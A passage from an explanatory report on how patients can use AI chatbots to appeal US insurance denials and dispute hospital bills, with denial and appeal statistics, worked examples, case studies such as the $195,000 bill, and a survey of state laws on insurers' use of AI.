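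AI has only a small role in an emergency like this. Before a planned admission, a chatbot can tell a family that the rule exists and help them find the hospital's number. It can also direct them to the Patient Advice and Liaison Service for worries about food, parking or a delayed discharge, which keeps the line free. If a patient is getting worse, the family should tell the ward staff immediately and, if nobody acts, call the number without first asking a chatbot whether the call is justified. They need only say what has changed and since when, for example, "She was talking this morning, and now she's confused and her hands are cold."

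## Appealing an insurer's refusal to pay

Under Martha's Rule, a hospital ward can't refuse a review by clinicians from outside the team. Americans with private insurance have a similar right when an insurer refuses to pay, and it is stronger in one respect, because the outside reviewer's decision binds the insurer. They usually have to ask the insurer to reconsider first, and few people do even that.

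The fullest official description of the procedure is CMS's *Coverage Appeals* (2025), a guide that the federal Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services wrote for people who help patients with insurance. The rules apply to most private plans, including most employers' plans. Medicare and Medicaid (the public program for people on low incomes) have their own procedures, often with shorter deadlines. For private plans, these are the longest times allowed:

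| Step | Care not yet received | Care already received | Urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer decides whether to pay | 15 days | 30 days | 72 hours |
| Patient files an internal appeal | 180 days | 180 days | 180 days, but by phone if necessary |
| Insurer decides the appeal | 30 days | 60 days | 72 hours |
| Patient requests an external review | 4 months | 4 months | Can request it together with the internal appeal |
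| Outside reviewer decides | 45 days | 45 days | 72 hours |

A case is urgent if waiting could seriously endanger the patient's life, health or ability to recover, or if a doctor who knows the patient thinks waiting would mean severe pain that only the requested treatment can control. Patients should get the doctor to state in writing that the case is urgent, because the insurer generally has to accept that judgment. *Internal appeals*, the government's web page for patients, lists a limit of four business days for urgent appeals, but the newer CMS guide lists 72 hours, so patients should quote the shorter limit.

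### Finding out why the insurer refused

The insurer must send a written notice with its reason for refusing to pay, the diagnosis and treatment codes and their meanings, and instructions for appealing. If the patient asks, it must also provide a free copy of the internal criteria it used. These criteria are worth requesting every time, because a phrase such as "not medically necessary" doesn't identify which requirement the treatment failed to meet. The patient also needs the full plan policy, which is much longer than the summary most people receive when they enroll.

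Most patients can also request their whole claim file. *Find Out Why Health Insurance Denied Your Claim*, a free tool from the investigative news organization ProPublica, writes the request. The file can include case notes, internal messages and recordings of phone calls. Some patients won their appeals after a recording showed that the insurer's staff had made a mistake. The insurer should send the file within 30 days, so a patient who asks right away will still have about five months to appeal.

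An LLM can explain the notice in ordinary language and find the relevant clause in a policy of a hundred pages. It can also help with a decision that many people skip, which is whether to write a medical argument at all. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans sold on HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own insurance. These were the main reasons insurers gave for refusing claims from providers in their networks, with a sensible first response to each:

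| Insurer's reason | Share of reasons | Where to start |
|---|---|---|
| "Other" | 36% | Ask the insurer for the specific reason |
| Administrative, such as a duplicate, late or incomplete claim | 25% | Ask the provider's billing office to correct it |
| The plan excludes the service | 13% | Check that the exclusion really covers this service |
| No prior authorization or referral | 9% | Ask the doctor's office whether it had approval or can still get it |
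| Not medically necessary | 5% | Appeal with medical evidence |

A letter of medical evidence suits only a refusal made on medical grounds. If a clerk misspelled the patient's name or entered the wrong treatment code, the billing office can send a corrected claim, which is usually quicker than an appeal. A chatbot can compare the codes on the notice with the doctor's note and point out a mismatch for the billing office to check. The 180-day deadline to appeal still matters, because a corrected claim may not extend it. If an in-network hospital filed the claim too late, its contract with the insurer often prevents it from billing the patient.

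Each share is a percentage of the reasons given for denials, and one claim can be denied for several reasons. The shares also vary widely between insurers. Medical necessity made up 38 percent of the reasons at Molina Healthcare of Mississippi, while a missing authorization or referral made up 97 percent at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Arizona. More importantly, the figures cover only claims for care that patients had already received. Insurers often judge medical need beforehand, through prior authorization, so medical evidence probably matters more in appeals of those decisions.

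### Writing the internal appeal

A patient can fill in the insurer's form or write a letter with their name, claim number and insurance number, and attach whatever supports the case. They should send copies, keep the originals, and note the date, name and job title of everyone they speak to. People with individual plans get only one internal appeal before external review, so a hasty letter can waste their only chance to persuade the insurer. Employers' plans may offer two internal appeals.

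Suppose a cook with rheumatoid arthritis changes jobs and insurers. Her new insurer refuses to pay for etanercept, an injected drug, because she has not completed three months on methotrexate, a much cheaper one. Insurers call this requirement step therapy. If she asks a chatbot to "write an appeal for etanercept", it may produce two eloquent pages on how well the drug works, which the insurer has not disputed.

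She requests the insurer's criteria instead. In this invented case, they accept either three months on methotrexate or a documented intolerance to it. She took methotrexate for ten weeks in 2024 and stopped when her liver tests worsened, but her new insurer has no record of this. She removes her identifying details from the documents and writes:

> Here are my denial notice, the insurer's criteria for etanercept and my medical records. List every criterion. Next to each one, quote the line in my records that meets it, or write "no evidence". Tell me which document would fill each gap. Then draft an appeal of no more than one page that deals only with the insurer's stated reason. Leave blanks for my name, insurance number and claim number.

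The chatbot finds no evidence of three months on methotrexate, but it does find the liver test. It also points out that nothing in her records explains why she stopped the drug. She gets that note from her former rheumatologist, and the letter becomes:

> I am appealing your refusal to cover etanercept. The reason in your notice is that I have not taken methotrexate for a full three months, but a documented intolerance also meets your criteria. I took methotrexate for ten weeks in 2024, and my rheumatologist stopped it after my liver enzyme ALT rose to four times the laboratory's upper limit. I attach the laboratory report, the pharmacy record and her note. Please approve etanercept, or tell me which criterion I still do not meet.

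The reviewer has little to weigh up, because the letter applies the insurer's own rule to documents the reviewer can check. Her doctor's office might settle the matter even faster through a peer-to-peer review, in which her doctor speaks to a doctor at the insurer. The American College of Rheumatology's *Denied but Not Defeated* suggests this, as well as complaining to the state insurance commissioner. A complaint generally won't work against employers that insure their own staff, as Michelle Maziar discovered in Atlanta.

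People who find the appeals process overwhelming can get human help. Thirty-one states and the District of Columbia have consumer assistance programs, which can often file an appeal for the patient.

### External review

If the insurer refuses again, the patient can take some disputes to an independent reviewer. This external review covers refusals that involve medical judgment, treatments the insurer considers experimental, and some disputes about surprise bills. It also covers cancellations in which the insurer accuses the patient of giving false information. It generally doesn't cover services the plan plainly excludes. Patients can skip the internal appeal if the insurer has seriously broken the rules for handling it.

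An external review is free or costs the patient at most $25, according to the government's *External Review* page, and a doctor can file the request on the patient's behalf. In the federally run process, the insurer has five business days to hand over its documents, and patients can add evidence, according to CMS's *HHS-Administered Federal External Review Process for Health Insurance Coverage*. A patient whose first appeal failed for lack of a document can therefore still supply it.

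Reviewers side with patients fairly often. UCSF's *Insurance Appeals* summarizes a study of 941 disputes over genetic tests for cancer in California, New York, Oregon and Washington from 2019 to 2023. Reviewers reversed the insurer's decision in nearly a third of them. KFF reports that reviewers reversed almost half of the decisions across all kinds of treatment in the same research.

These reviews are rare. People in marketplace plans filed at least 5,881 in 2024, equal to about 4 percent of the internal appeals that insurers had rejected. One likely reason is that many people don't know they can request one. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 34 percent of marketplace enrollees knew they had a right to take a dispute to a government agency or independent expert. A chatbot can tell patients about this right.

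### How often people appeal and win

HealthCare.gov insurers refused about 85 million in-network claims in 2024, or 19 percent of those they received. Patients appealed at least 262,982 of these refusals, about three in every thousand. KFF reports that insurers upheld 66 percent of the appealed refusals, but its raw counts, 165,863 out of 262,982, give 63 percent. Depending on which figure is right, insurers reversed about 89,000 or 97,000 refusals.

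Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of Medicare, looks very different in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026):

| 2024 | Marketplace claims, after care | Medicare Advantage requests, before care |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 85 million | 4.1 million |
| Share appealed | 0.3% | 11.5% |
| Share of appeals won | 34% | 80.7%, fully or partly |
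| Refusals reversed | About 89,000 | About 380,000 |
| Reversed per 1,000 refusals | About 1 | About 93 |

Much of this gap comes from comparing different things. The marketplace total includes duplicate claims and other errors that no patient would appeal. A doctor's office also has a strong reason to act on a refusal before treatment, because the treatment cannot easily go ahead without approval.

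Newer figures allow a fairer comparison because they cover refusals before treatment in every program. In 2025, the largest insurers reversed 67 percent of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47 percent in Medicaid plans and 43 percent in marketplace plans, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Medicare Advantage insurers may reverse a larger share because they must send every appeal they reject to an independent reviewer, which gives them a reason to reconsider carefully. In the other programs, patients have to request any outside review themselves.

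The odds of winning an appeal also vary by insurer. Among large marketplace insurers, Health Care Service Corporation reversed 16 percent of the refusals people appealed, and Centene reversed 54 percent. The insurer may therefore affect a person's chances more than the quality of the appeal letter does.

Patients and doctors tend to appeal when they think they can win, so these rates do not show that insurers would reverse four in five of the Medicare Advantage refusals that nobody appealed. KFF adds that a reversal can mean the insurer was wrong at first or the original request lacked a document.

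Appeal rates are higher in surveys of patients than in insurers' records. The Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans* describes a 2025 survey in which about half of the privately insured people who reported a refusal had challenged it. People probably remember the refusals that kept them from getting treatment or cost them money and forget the rest, and some may count a phone call as a challenge. Respondents who did not challenge a refusal often thought an appeal would make no difference, doubted they had a right to one, or did not know whom to contact.

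Among people who challenged a refusal before treatment, 30 percent got the recommended care approved, a quarter got something else approved, and a third got nothing approved. Nearly 80 percent of those who had received an answer waited two weeks or more. Among people who challenged a refusal to pay for care they had already received, a third had their bill reduced or canceled.

### Services that write appeals

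Anyone can draft an appeal with a general chatbot, as the cook did. Several specialized services also exist, and they differ mainly in where they get their evidence and how much they do after writing the letter.

*Fight Health Insurance — With Help From AI* (Weissmann, 2024) describes how Holden Karau, a San Francisco software engineer, built the tool Fight Health Insurance. She had learned the rules while fighting her own insurers, including over rehabilitation after a driver hit her scooter. Her first version justified one treatment by citing the "llama llama virus", which doesn't exist. She then trained the model on thousands of published decisions from California's independent medical reviews, which give the diagnosis, the treatment and the reviewer's reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Users scan their refusal letter, remove personal details and can add their own account and plan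 documents. The tool returns several draft appeals to choose from and edit.

Counterforce Health, a free service from North Carolina, also uses external review decisions, along with billing codes and lawsuits against insurers. Patients upload the refusal, their policy and their records. CityView's *Counterforce Health, an NC-based company, uses AI to fight health insurance denials* reports that the service produces a letter with citations in under a minute. The company has also been developing a voice agent called Maxwell, which costs it about $1.50 per ten minutes, to phone insurers and press for a reply. These calls could help with the part of an appeal that exhausts people most. The charity Triage Cancer offers a similar letter service, *Triage Health Appeals Navigator*, but patients send the letters themselves.

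Claimable writes and sends appeals for patients for about $50 a case. In *Revealed*, the company's own account, Veigulis explains that patients answer questions and upload their paperwork, then one set of AI models researches and writes the appeal and another checks it for errors. PYMNTS's *Insurance Denials Meet Their Match in AI-Powered Appeals* reports that the software draws only on selected medical studies, laws, policies and earlier appeals, to stop it from inventing things. This restriction limits the service's coverage, which in April 2026 was 28 conditions and 90 treatments. Claimable sends the letter to the insurer's appeals department and sometimes to executives, politicians and journalists.

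Claimable has also signed deals with four drugmakers to appeal for patients whose insurers refused a treatment. The drugmaker and the patient usually both want the insurer to pay for the drug, but their interests can differ if the insurer's cheaper alternative would work just as well. Counterforce is free for patients. Its founder, Neal Shah, expects to eventually charge clinics and other companies and to use its database of claims, according to Axios' *RTP startup uses AI to fight health insurance denials*. Patients have good reason to ask any such service who pays for it and what happens to their records. Karau suggests using a temporary email address on her site because a future buyer of the business could acquire its data.

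Shah has said that Counterforce's rate of invented information is zero. No published test supports that figure, but tests of general models suggest that invented medical facts are now uncommon in letters of this kind. In *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026), three commercial models wrote letters for 45 physician-checked scenarios. The models' average scores were above 97 percent, and the researchers detected no invented clinical facts. With about 135 letters, that result is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 2 percent.

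The letters were much weaker on administrative details. The researchers identified six kinds that the models could not reliably supply and that would have to come from other data. This matters because many refusals have administrative causes. Patients should check every number, date and code in an AI-written letter against the original documents.

### Whether AI appeals win more often

The companies report high success rates. IBTimes UK's *Claimable* put that company's rate above 85 percent over hundreds of appeals, but by April 2026 the figure was about 75 percent. For Counterforce, GrepBeat's *Durham-Based Counterforce Health Uses AI to Appeal Insurance Claim Denials* (2025) gave just over 50 percent. CareYaya, Shah's other company, later gave 70 percent in *ABC News WTVD Spotlights Counterforce Health*. When Weissmann first asked Karau in 2024 how her users' appeals had turned out, she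 had little information. A few weeks later she told him that insurers had approved some, but she gave no rate.

No one outside the companies has published a check of these figures, and even if they are accurate, they don't show that AI letters work better than others. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal and to spend an hour and $50 doing so. Claimable also chooses which conditions and treatments it handles, and it has an incentive to start with those where appeals are likely to succeed. Patients who win may also be more likely to report their results.

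A made-up example shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose strong cases win 80 percent of the time and weak ones 20 percent, whoever writes the letter. If half of ordinary appeals are strong, ordinary appeals succeed 50 percent of the time. A service whose letters make no difference would still win 74 percent of its appeals (0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 20) if nine in ten of its users had strong cases.

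The usual success rate for appeals depends on the kind of plan, the insurer and whether the patient has already had the treatment, so a company can find a flattering comparison using accurate figures. In 2025, Shah compared Counterforce's success rate of just over 50 percent with 40 percent for appeals in general, but in an interview with the HealthWell Foundation (2026), he said that up to 75 percent of all appeals succeed. A 70 percent success rate is no improvement on that figure.

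No randomized trial or other controlled comparison appears to have tested whether AI letters help patients win appeals. A fair trial would randomly assign people with recent refusals to an AI letter or a good ordinary template, then compare outcomes for everyone, including those who never sent an appeal. Two studies instead graded AI-written letters without sending them to an insurer. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* scored them against a checklist. *Quality assessment of large language model–generated prior authorization letters in nephrology* (Aiumtrakul, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2026) judged the correctness and reasoning of letters that ChatGPT-5 wrote for 29 kidney-care scenarios.

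*Health Insurance Coverage Rule Interpretation Corpus* (2025) states that some reviewers give appeal letters little consideration, so a generic or even inaccurate letter does no harm. With such a reviewer, sending the appeal and any missing document would matter more than how well the letter is written.

The closest thing to a controlled result comes from software that a clinic used before any refusal had happened. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* compared 2,403 radiotherapy requests that doctors submitted through an automated tool with 4,148 earlier requests. The initial refusal rate fell from 7.6 to 2.6 percent, and it fell at all seven insurers for which the study gives separate figures. Insurers' policies may have changed between the two periods, which could explain part of the drop. Still, the result suggests that a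 complete request can prevent many refusals. Before an expensive treatment, patients can ask the doctor's office for the insurer's criteria and use AI to check that the request addresses each one.

### What more appeals would change

AI could help patients as a group even if its letters are no better than anyone else's, because so few people appeal now. *Variation in medical claim denials*, a study of claims from hospitals and other providers, uses a simple relation. The share of refusals that end in payment equals the share that people appeal multiplied by the share of appeals they win. In numbers of claims:

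reversals = refusals × share appealed × share won

In 2024, 34 percent of the roughly 263,000 appeals to marketplace plans succeeded, reversing about 89,000 denials. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI made appeals ten times as common and that the success rate fell by half because many of the new cases were weaker. Then 2.63 million appeals at 17 percent would produce about 447,000 reversals, five times as many. If the original appeals still succeeded as often as before, only about 15 percent of the new ones would need to succeed to reach that total. With ten times as many appeals, there would be fewer reversals than in 2024 only if the overall success rate fell below 3.4 percent.

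The second figure is not a forecast, because it assumes that insurers would keep judging appeals as they do now. They could instead respond to many more letters with AI of their own (discussed in the section on how institutions adapt). The figure also assumes that 2.63 million people have a refusal worth appealing. That is only about 3 percent of the 85 million refusals, but many of those are duplicates or clerical errors that cost the patient nothing. Even 447,000 reversals would leave more than 99 percent of the refusals in place.

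A reversal removes a bill if the patient has already received the care, but if the patient is still waiting for it, the reversal's value depends partly on how long it took. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 41 percent of people who reported a refusal before treatment said it delayed their care, and 28 percent said a health problem got worse because of it. An appeal letter that takes a minute to write saves the patient days, but the insurer may still take 30 days to answer unless the patient qualifies for an urgent appeal.

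Use of external review may have more room to grow than use of internal appeals, because the insurer doesn't make the decision and fewer than one in twenty rejected appeals go on to external review. Medicare Advantage patients get an outside review automatically. An AI agent could make the process nearly automatic for other patients by reading the insurer's rejection of an appeal when it arrives, checking whether the dispute qualifies, and drafting the request for the patient to sign.

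## Disputing a hospital bill

A patient who loses an insurance appeal, or has no insurer, can still dispute the hospital's bill. This can save money because American hospitals often accept far less than they first ask for.

### Why the first price isn't final

Hospitals have a list price for every service, but Medicare sets its own prices and private insurers negotiate discounts. KFF Health News reported that a hospital billed about $61,000 for Lauren Hughes's care. Her insurer's discount removed about $40,000, the insurer paid nearly $21,000, and Hughes owed $250. In a more extreme case, reported by Michigan Public (2019), a Montana clinic charged one man $13,867.74 per dialysis session, about 59 times what Medicare pays. Uninsured patients have no insurer to negotiate a discount for them, so they may get a bill at the list price.

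Bills also contain mistakes. Hospitals identify most services by standard Current Procedural Terminology (CPT) codes. A hospital may charge twice for the same service, charge for something that never happened, or "unbundle" a procedure by billing separately for parts that one code already covers. KFF Health News' *A Billing Expert Saved Big After Finding an Incorrect Charge* describes how Sunita Kalsariya, who manages billing for a medical practice, discovered that a hospital had charged her family nearly $7,000 for a procedure her husband never had.

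Under the federal No Surprises Act, in force since 2022, insured patients who need emergency care at a hospital outside their network generally pay no more than they would at one in the network. The Act doesn't cover ground ambulances. Uninsured patients who schedule care are entitled to an estimate and can dispute a bill that is at least $400 higher.

Nonprofit hospitals must also offer financial assistance, usually called charity care, which reduces or cancels the bills of patients whose income is below a level the hospital sets. An Arm and a Leg's *New Lessons in the Fight for Charity Care* (2024) cites research by Dollar For, an organization that helps people apply, suggesting that fewer than one-third of those who qualify receive it.

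### What to do, in order

Patients should not ignore a large bill or pay it immediately. Michigan Public (2023) describes a patient named Birch who went to court in Tennessee without a lawyer and agreed to pay the full $11,590.10, plus court costs, at $100 a month. The court added 7 percent interest, which would have taken about two-thirds of each early payment.

Insured patients should compare the bill with the insurer's explanation of benefits, a notice showing what the insurer paid and what the patient owes. In An Arm and a Leg's *We wiped out almost $10k of my roommate’s medical bills*, this comparison showed that one very large hospital bill had no matching notice, which put almost $10,000 in charges in doubt. A missing notice may mean the hospital never billed the insurer.

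A patient can request an itemized bill, which should give the date, CPT code and price of every charge. A chatbot can draft the request and explain the codes, but it can only guess which services a line such as "cardiology" covers. If the billing office stalls, the patient can request the records under HIPAA, which covers billing records as well as medical ones.

**Patients should check whether they qualify for charity care** before disputing individual charges, because it can remove the whole bill. AI is good at reading a long assistance policy, comparing it with the patient's income and household size, and listing the documents to send. The patient should give it the hospital's own policy, since income limits vary and the chatbot may supply the wrong limit. Nonprofit hospitals must accept applications for at least 240 days after the first bill. Billing offices don't always encourage people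 to apply. On the charity care episode, which KFF Health News also published, a listener named Clara said her billing office kept telling her to start making small payments.

A chatbot can check a hundred charges against the medical record in minutes and flag repeats and overlaps. Some flags will be wrong, and disputing a correct charge gives the billing office an easy reason to dismiss the other disputes. Patients can usefully compare prices with Medicare's rate and with the cash price that hospitals must post online. Medicare's look-up tool for physician fees doesn't show what Medicare pays for the hospital's own charges, so a chatbot that confuses the two payments may suggest an unrealistic offer. An Arm and a Leg describes a patient named Sandeep who decoded a hospital's price file and learned that the hospital charged uninsured people about $1,000 less than it was asking him to pay.

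**A patient can write to the billing office with a settlement offer.** AI can draft the letter, which should list the errors and offer to pay a specific sum on a specific date to settle the account in full. The patient should get the hospital's agreement in writing before paying, because the hospital may otherwise treat the money as a first installment.

**A patient can escalate if the office refuses.** They can write to the hospital's executives, complain to the state attorney general, as Kalsariya did, or go to small claims court. An Arm and a Leg describes how Jeffrey Fox, without a lawyer, beat the University of California in small claims court over the bill for a simple test. AI can keep track of deadlines, and the most important are those for court dates and debt collectors' notices. A patient who misses a court date can lose automatically. After a collector's notice, a patient generally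 has 30 days to dispute the debt in writing and make the collector pause until it verifies the debt.

Patients can research a bill carefully and still lose the dispute. KFF Health News' *Wrestling With a Giant* describes how Sandeep disputed a fee of about $1,300 for using the emergency room. He looked up the codes and called the hospital, his insurer and a mediation service, but the fee was legal and his efforts failed. Even an obvious mistake can take a long time to fix. In KFF Health News' *Winning a Two-Year Fight Over a Bogus Bill*, staff repeatedly agreed that a patient named Meagan had been right to complain, but the bills kept coming.

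### An invented bill

Suppose an uninsured woman with a stomach bug goes to a nonprofit hospital's emergency department and later receives this itemized bill. All the amounts are invented:

| Charge and CPT code | Hospital's price | Medicare's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visit, level 4 (99284) | $2,400 | $400 |
| Comprehensive metabolic panel (80053) | $480 | $10 |
| Creatinine blood test (82565) | $120 | Included in the panel |
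| Fluids by drip, first hour (96360) | $1,000 | $200 |
| **Total** | **$4,000** | **$610** |

The hospital's assistance policy cancels the bills of single people who earn less than $31,000. If she earned $29,000, she would owe nothing and could stop there. She earns $52,000 and doesn't qualify, so she asks a chatbot:

> Here are my itemized bill and the notes from my emergency visit, with my name removed. For each charge, explain the code and quote the line in my notes that shows I received the service, or write "no evidence". List any charge that another one already includes. Tell me where you are unsure.

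The chatbot points out that the metabolic panel includes creatinine. It finds no evidence of a drip, and her notes record that she drank fluids instead. It also wrongly flags the emergency doctor's separate bill as a duplicate because both bills have the code 99284. The hospital charges for its staff and equipment and the doctor charges for the doctor's own work, so both can use the same code.

She checks that the laboratory measured her creatinine only once, looks up the hospital's cash prices and writes:

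> Please remove two charges from my bill. The metabolic panel already includes the $120 creatinine test, and my notes show that I drank fluids and did not have the $1,000 drip. That leaves $2,880. Your posted cash price for the remaining services is $1,500, and Medicare pays about $410. I can pay $700 within ten days of your written confirmation that it settles the account in full.

The hospital may refuse $700, but it would struggle to justify asking for more than its own cash price. If she pays $1,500, correcting the two errors has saved her $1,120 and the price comparison another $1,380, while charity care would have saved her the whole $4,000.

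### The $195,000 bill

The best-known dispute of this kind involved a 62-year-old man who died of a heart attack in June 2025, soon after his health insurance lapsed. A hospital in Ventura, California, billed $195,628 for four hours of care, according to Briefly's *I used Claude to negotiate $163,000 off a family member's hospital bill*, which summarizes an article by the man's brother-in-law, Matt Rosenberg. The widow planned to pay the bill from the life insurance until a relative advised her to wait.

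Rosenberg demanded the standard billing codes, which he said took the hospital months to provide, and gave them to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. 3DTested's *Grieving family uses AI chatbot to cut hospital bill* reports that Claude found the hospital had charged for a main procedure and again for every component of it. Medicare would have rejected about $100,000 of these charges. Rosenberg checked the findings with ChatGPT and his own research, then wrote a letter with Claude's help threatening legal action, bad publicity and appearances before legislative committees.

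Accounts differ on the final sum. Moneywise's *New York man lost brother-in-law to a heart attack* and *Gen AI is coming for medical bills* (2026), from HFMA, an association of hospital finance staff, both give $37,000. According to MedBound Times' *How an AI Chatbot Helped a U.S. Family Slash $195,000 Hospital Bill*, the hospital came down to $37,000 and the family eventually settled for $33,000. The earliest evidence supports the lower figure. An online discussion from the day of Rosenberg's original post, copied on frontpage, has $33,000 in its title, and taking $163,000 off the bill leaves about $32,600. The cardiologist and other doctors billed separately, so the family's total was higher.

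Rosenberg had a lot of leverage besides the AI. The family hadn't paid yet, had money to offer, and could tell the press about a grieving widow with an enormous bill. Several people in the online discussion doubted that the hospital needed much persuading, since billing offices know their list prices are hard to defend. Weissmann (2025), in *I'm getting (cautiously) AI-curious*, noted that Rosenberg had also taken the usual steps of getting the codes and looking up Medicare's prices.

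Hospitals and clinics made larger cuts to bills before chatbots existed. In 2018, a Texas hospital reduced a teacher's bill from $108,951 to $332 within days of a news story about it, according to KFF Health News' *Bill Of The Month*. The company that ran the Montana dialysis clinic waived a $524,600 bill after similar coverage.

Claude's analysis may also have been partly wrong. Claude objected to charges for services that Medicare pays for only when a hospital has admitted the patient. But Medicare makes an exception for some emergency procedures on patients who die before admission, which could have applied here. And Medicare's billing rules govern claims sent to Medicare, so a hospital doesn't necessarily break the law by ignoring them when it bills an uninsured patient. The rules were still a good basis for arguing about a fair price.

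The hospital had suggested charity care, but the family refused because they wanted a fair price. Refusing may have cost them money. California limits what hospitals can charge uninsured patients to roughly what public insurance would pay if their household income is no more than four times the federal poverty level. The accounts don't give the widow's income, but if she qualified, she may have had a legal right to a price that Rosenberg had to negotiate. Before offering anything, she also needed to know whether state law made her personally responsible for the debt.

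### What popular chatbots missed

The New York Times investigated AI-assisted disputes in April 2026, in the article that the Miami Herald reprinted. Its main success story was about Jackie Davalos. A collection agency told her that she owed a Washington hospital $22,604 for treatment after a fall two years earlier. She said she had never received a bill, and the hospital had wrongly recorded her as uninsured. When she and her partner, Walter Kerr, first disputed the debt, the hospital's parent company removed only a medication charge. Kerr then uploaded her records to Claude and used many of its arguments in a letter to executives. Soon after, the hospital canceled the whole bill.

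Ariel Levinson-Waldman, who runs a legal aid center, reviewed a summary of the dispute for the Times and thought Claude was only partly right. Some of the rules Claude suggested the hospital had broken applied to insurers or outside debt collectors, and it missed other options. The hospital said it canceled the debt after receiving updated information, so a short letter pointing out the insurance mistake might have worked just as well. Weak legal arguments may do little harm in a letter to executives, but they are riskier in court, where the other side has a lawyer.

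In another case, Joel Bachar asked ChatGPT in late 2024 why his health plan covered so little of an MRI scan. It offered no solutions, and he paid $1,170. When he repeated the conversation recently, it suggested asking for a discount for quick payment. But the head of a company that earns its money disputing bills faulted it for telling him the plan had applied his benefits correctly, without enough information to know, and for not suggesting that he check the bill for errors, though the omission is easy to verify.

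The most expensive omission was charity care. In *Chatbots haven't totally nailed fighting medical bills*, Davenport (2026) reports that Jared Walker, the founder of Dollar For, told the Times that ChatGPT downplayed charity care when he asked about a hospital bill. This was a single test, and Walker's organization exists to promote charity care. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patients use chatbots to fight medical bills* notes that chatbots did direct some patients to financial assistance, but patients can't count on that. Davenport estimates that as many as 60 percent of Americans may qualify for charity care. Patients can ask directly: "Does this hospital offer charity care, where is its policy, and do I qualify?"

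These are all individual reports of success, so they don't show how often AI-assisted disputes succeed. Some of the people Kerr later helped were still waiting for an answer.

In future, patients may also lose the leverage of an unpaid bill. *Hospital Prepayment Requirements Add New Wrinkles to Patients’ Financial Responsibility* (Appleby, 2026) reports that hospitals increasingly ask for payment before they provide care. Patients with a scheduled procedure may therefore want to apply for charity care and compare prices before the hospital asks for a deposit.

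## How hospitals and insurers adapt, and which patients are left out

Many of the successes described so far came before institutions had much reason to prepare for patients with AI. In early 2026, the hospital billing managers HFMA interviewed said their teams had not yet received queries prompted by ChatGPT, although staff can rarely tell who drafted a letter. Hospitals and insurers also have many AI tools of their own, and if they change how they decide, bill and reply, a method that worked in 2025 may stop working.

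### How insurers use AI to review claims

Insurers have long used software that follows fixed rules, such as approving a request when the diagnosis and treatment codes match. Newer systems learn from past claims and predict whether the plan will cover a new one, according to KFF. The prediction can be wrong if the request lacks key information or the past data were biased. KFF cites an algorithm that used spending as a measure of medical need. It greatly underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose care often costs less because they have less access to it.

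State insurance regulators surveyed 93 insurers and found that 84 percent used AI or machine learning for some purpose. Thirty-seven percent used AI for prior authorization and 44 percent for processing claims, according to the regulators' figures in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. The brief adds that many insurers do not document how accurate their models are or test them for bias.

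Insurers and their critics disagree about whether insurers use AI to deny care. The first section described Carol Clemens, whose insurer stopped paying for her nursing facility when she could barely speak. *AI-Generated Denials* (Ziegler, 2026) describes a Minnesota lawsuit alleging that UnitedHealth used AI in such cases "in place of real medical professionals". A California lawsuit makes similar claims against Cigna. Spokespeople for both companies told Healthcare Brew (2025) that they do not use AI to deny coverage, while hospitals and doctors said that insurers do.

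Both accounts could be partly true if software recommends a refusal and a person signs it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A doctor formally made each decision, but nobody can read a medical record in that time.

The federal government has begun to use AI reviewers too. In 2026, Medicare started a trial in six states in which technology companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain services. The trial covers patients in traditional Medicare, which had rarely required prior authorization. The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent. Tahir (2026), in *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reports that doctors and patients described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape.

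Insurers are also using AI earlier in the process, to help decide which patients to flag, which treatments to approve in advance and what care to recommend, according to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision* (2026). This could weaken patients' position, because if an insurer's AI steers a patient or doctor away from a treatment before anyone requests it, there is no refusal to appeal.

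### State laws on insurers' AI

By April 2026, nine states had laws specifically on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights. Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan (2026), in *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*, describe the laws that six states passed that spring:

| State | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Alabama | Insurers must base AI-assisted decisions on the patient's own history and certify each year that they monitor the AI's accuracy |
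| Georgia | Insurers may use AI, but a licensed provider must review and approve each refusal |
| Indiana | Insurers may not move a claim to a cheaper code on AI's word alone, and providers may not submit AI-prepared claims without human review |
| Maryland | Insurers must report their refusals every quarter and whether AI played a part |
| Utah | Insurers must disclose their use of AI to patients, providers and the state, and clinicians must use independent judgment when refusing |
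| Washington | Only a qualified health professional may refuse a request, and insurers must report how many refusals involved AI |

The Utah and Georgia laws take effect in January 2027. Most of these laws rely on human review, which can be cursory, as Cigna's 1.2-second reviews show. Utah's law requires "independent medical judgment", which is more than a signature, but a patient would struggle to prove that a reviewer hadn't used it. Maryland's law may work better because it doesn't depend on how a reviewer reached a decision. The state's insurance commissioner can investigate an insurer whose refusals rise sharply, whatever the cause.

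The laws also don't apply to many refusals. Most cover only judgments about medical need, but insurers refuse far more completed claims for administrative reasons than for lack of medical need, as the section on appeals described. Federal law also generally exempts private employers that insure their own staff from state insurance rules. Most workers with employer coverage are in such plans, so even a strong state law may not protect them. Employers could ask for similar protections when they hire an insurer to run their plan. Connecticut has set such rules for its own state employees' plans, according to *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* (Golvala, 2026).

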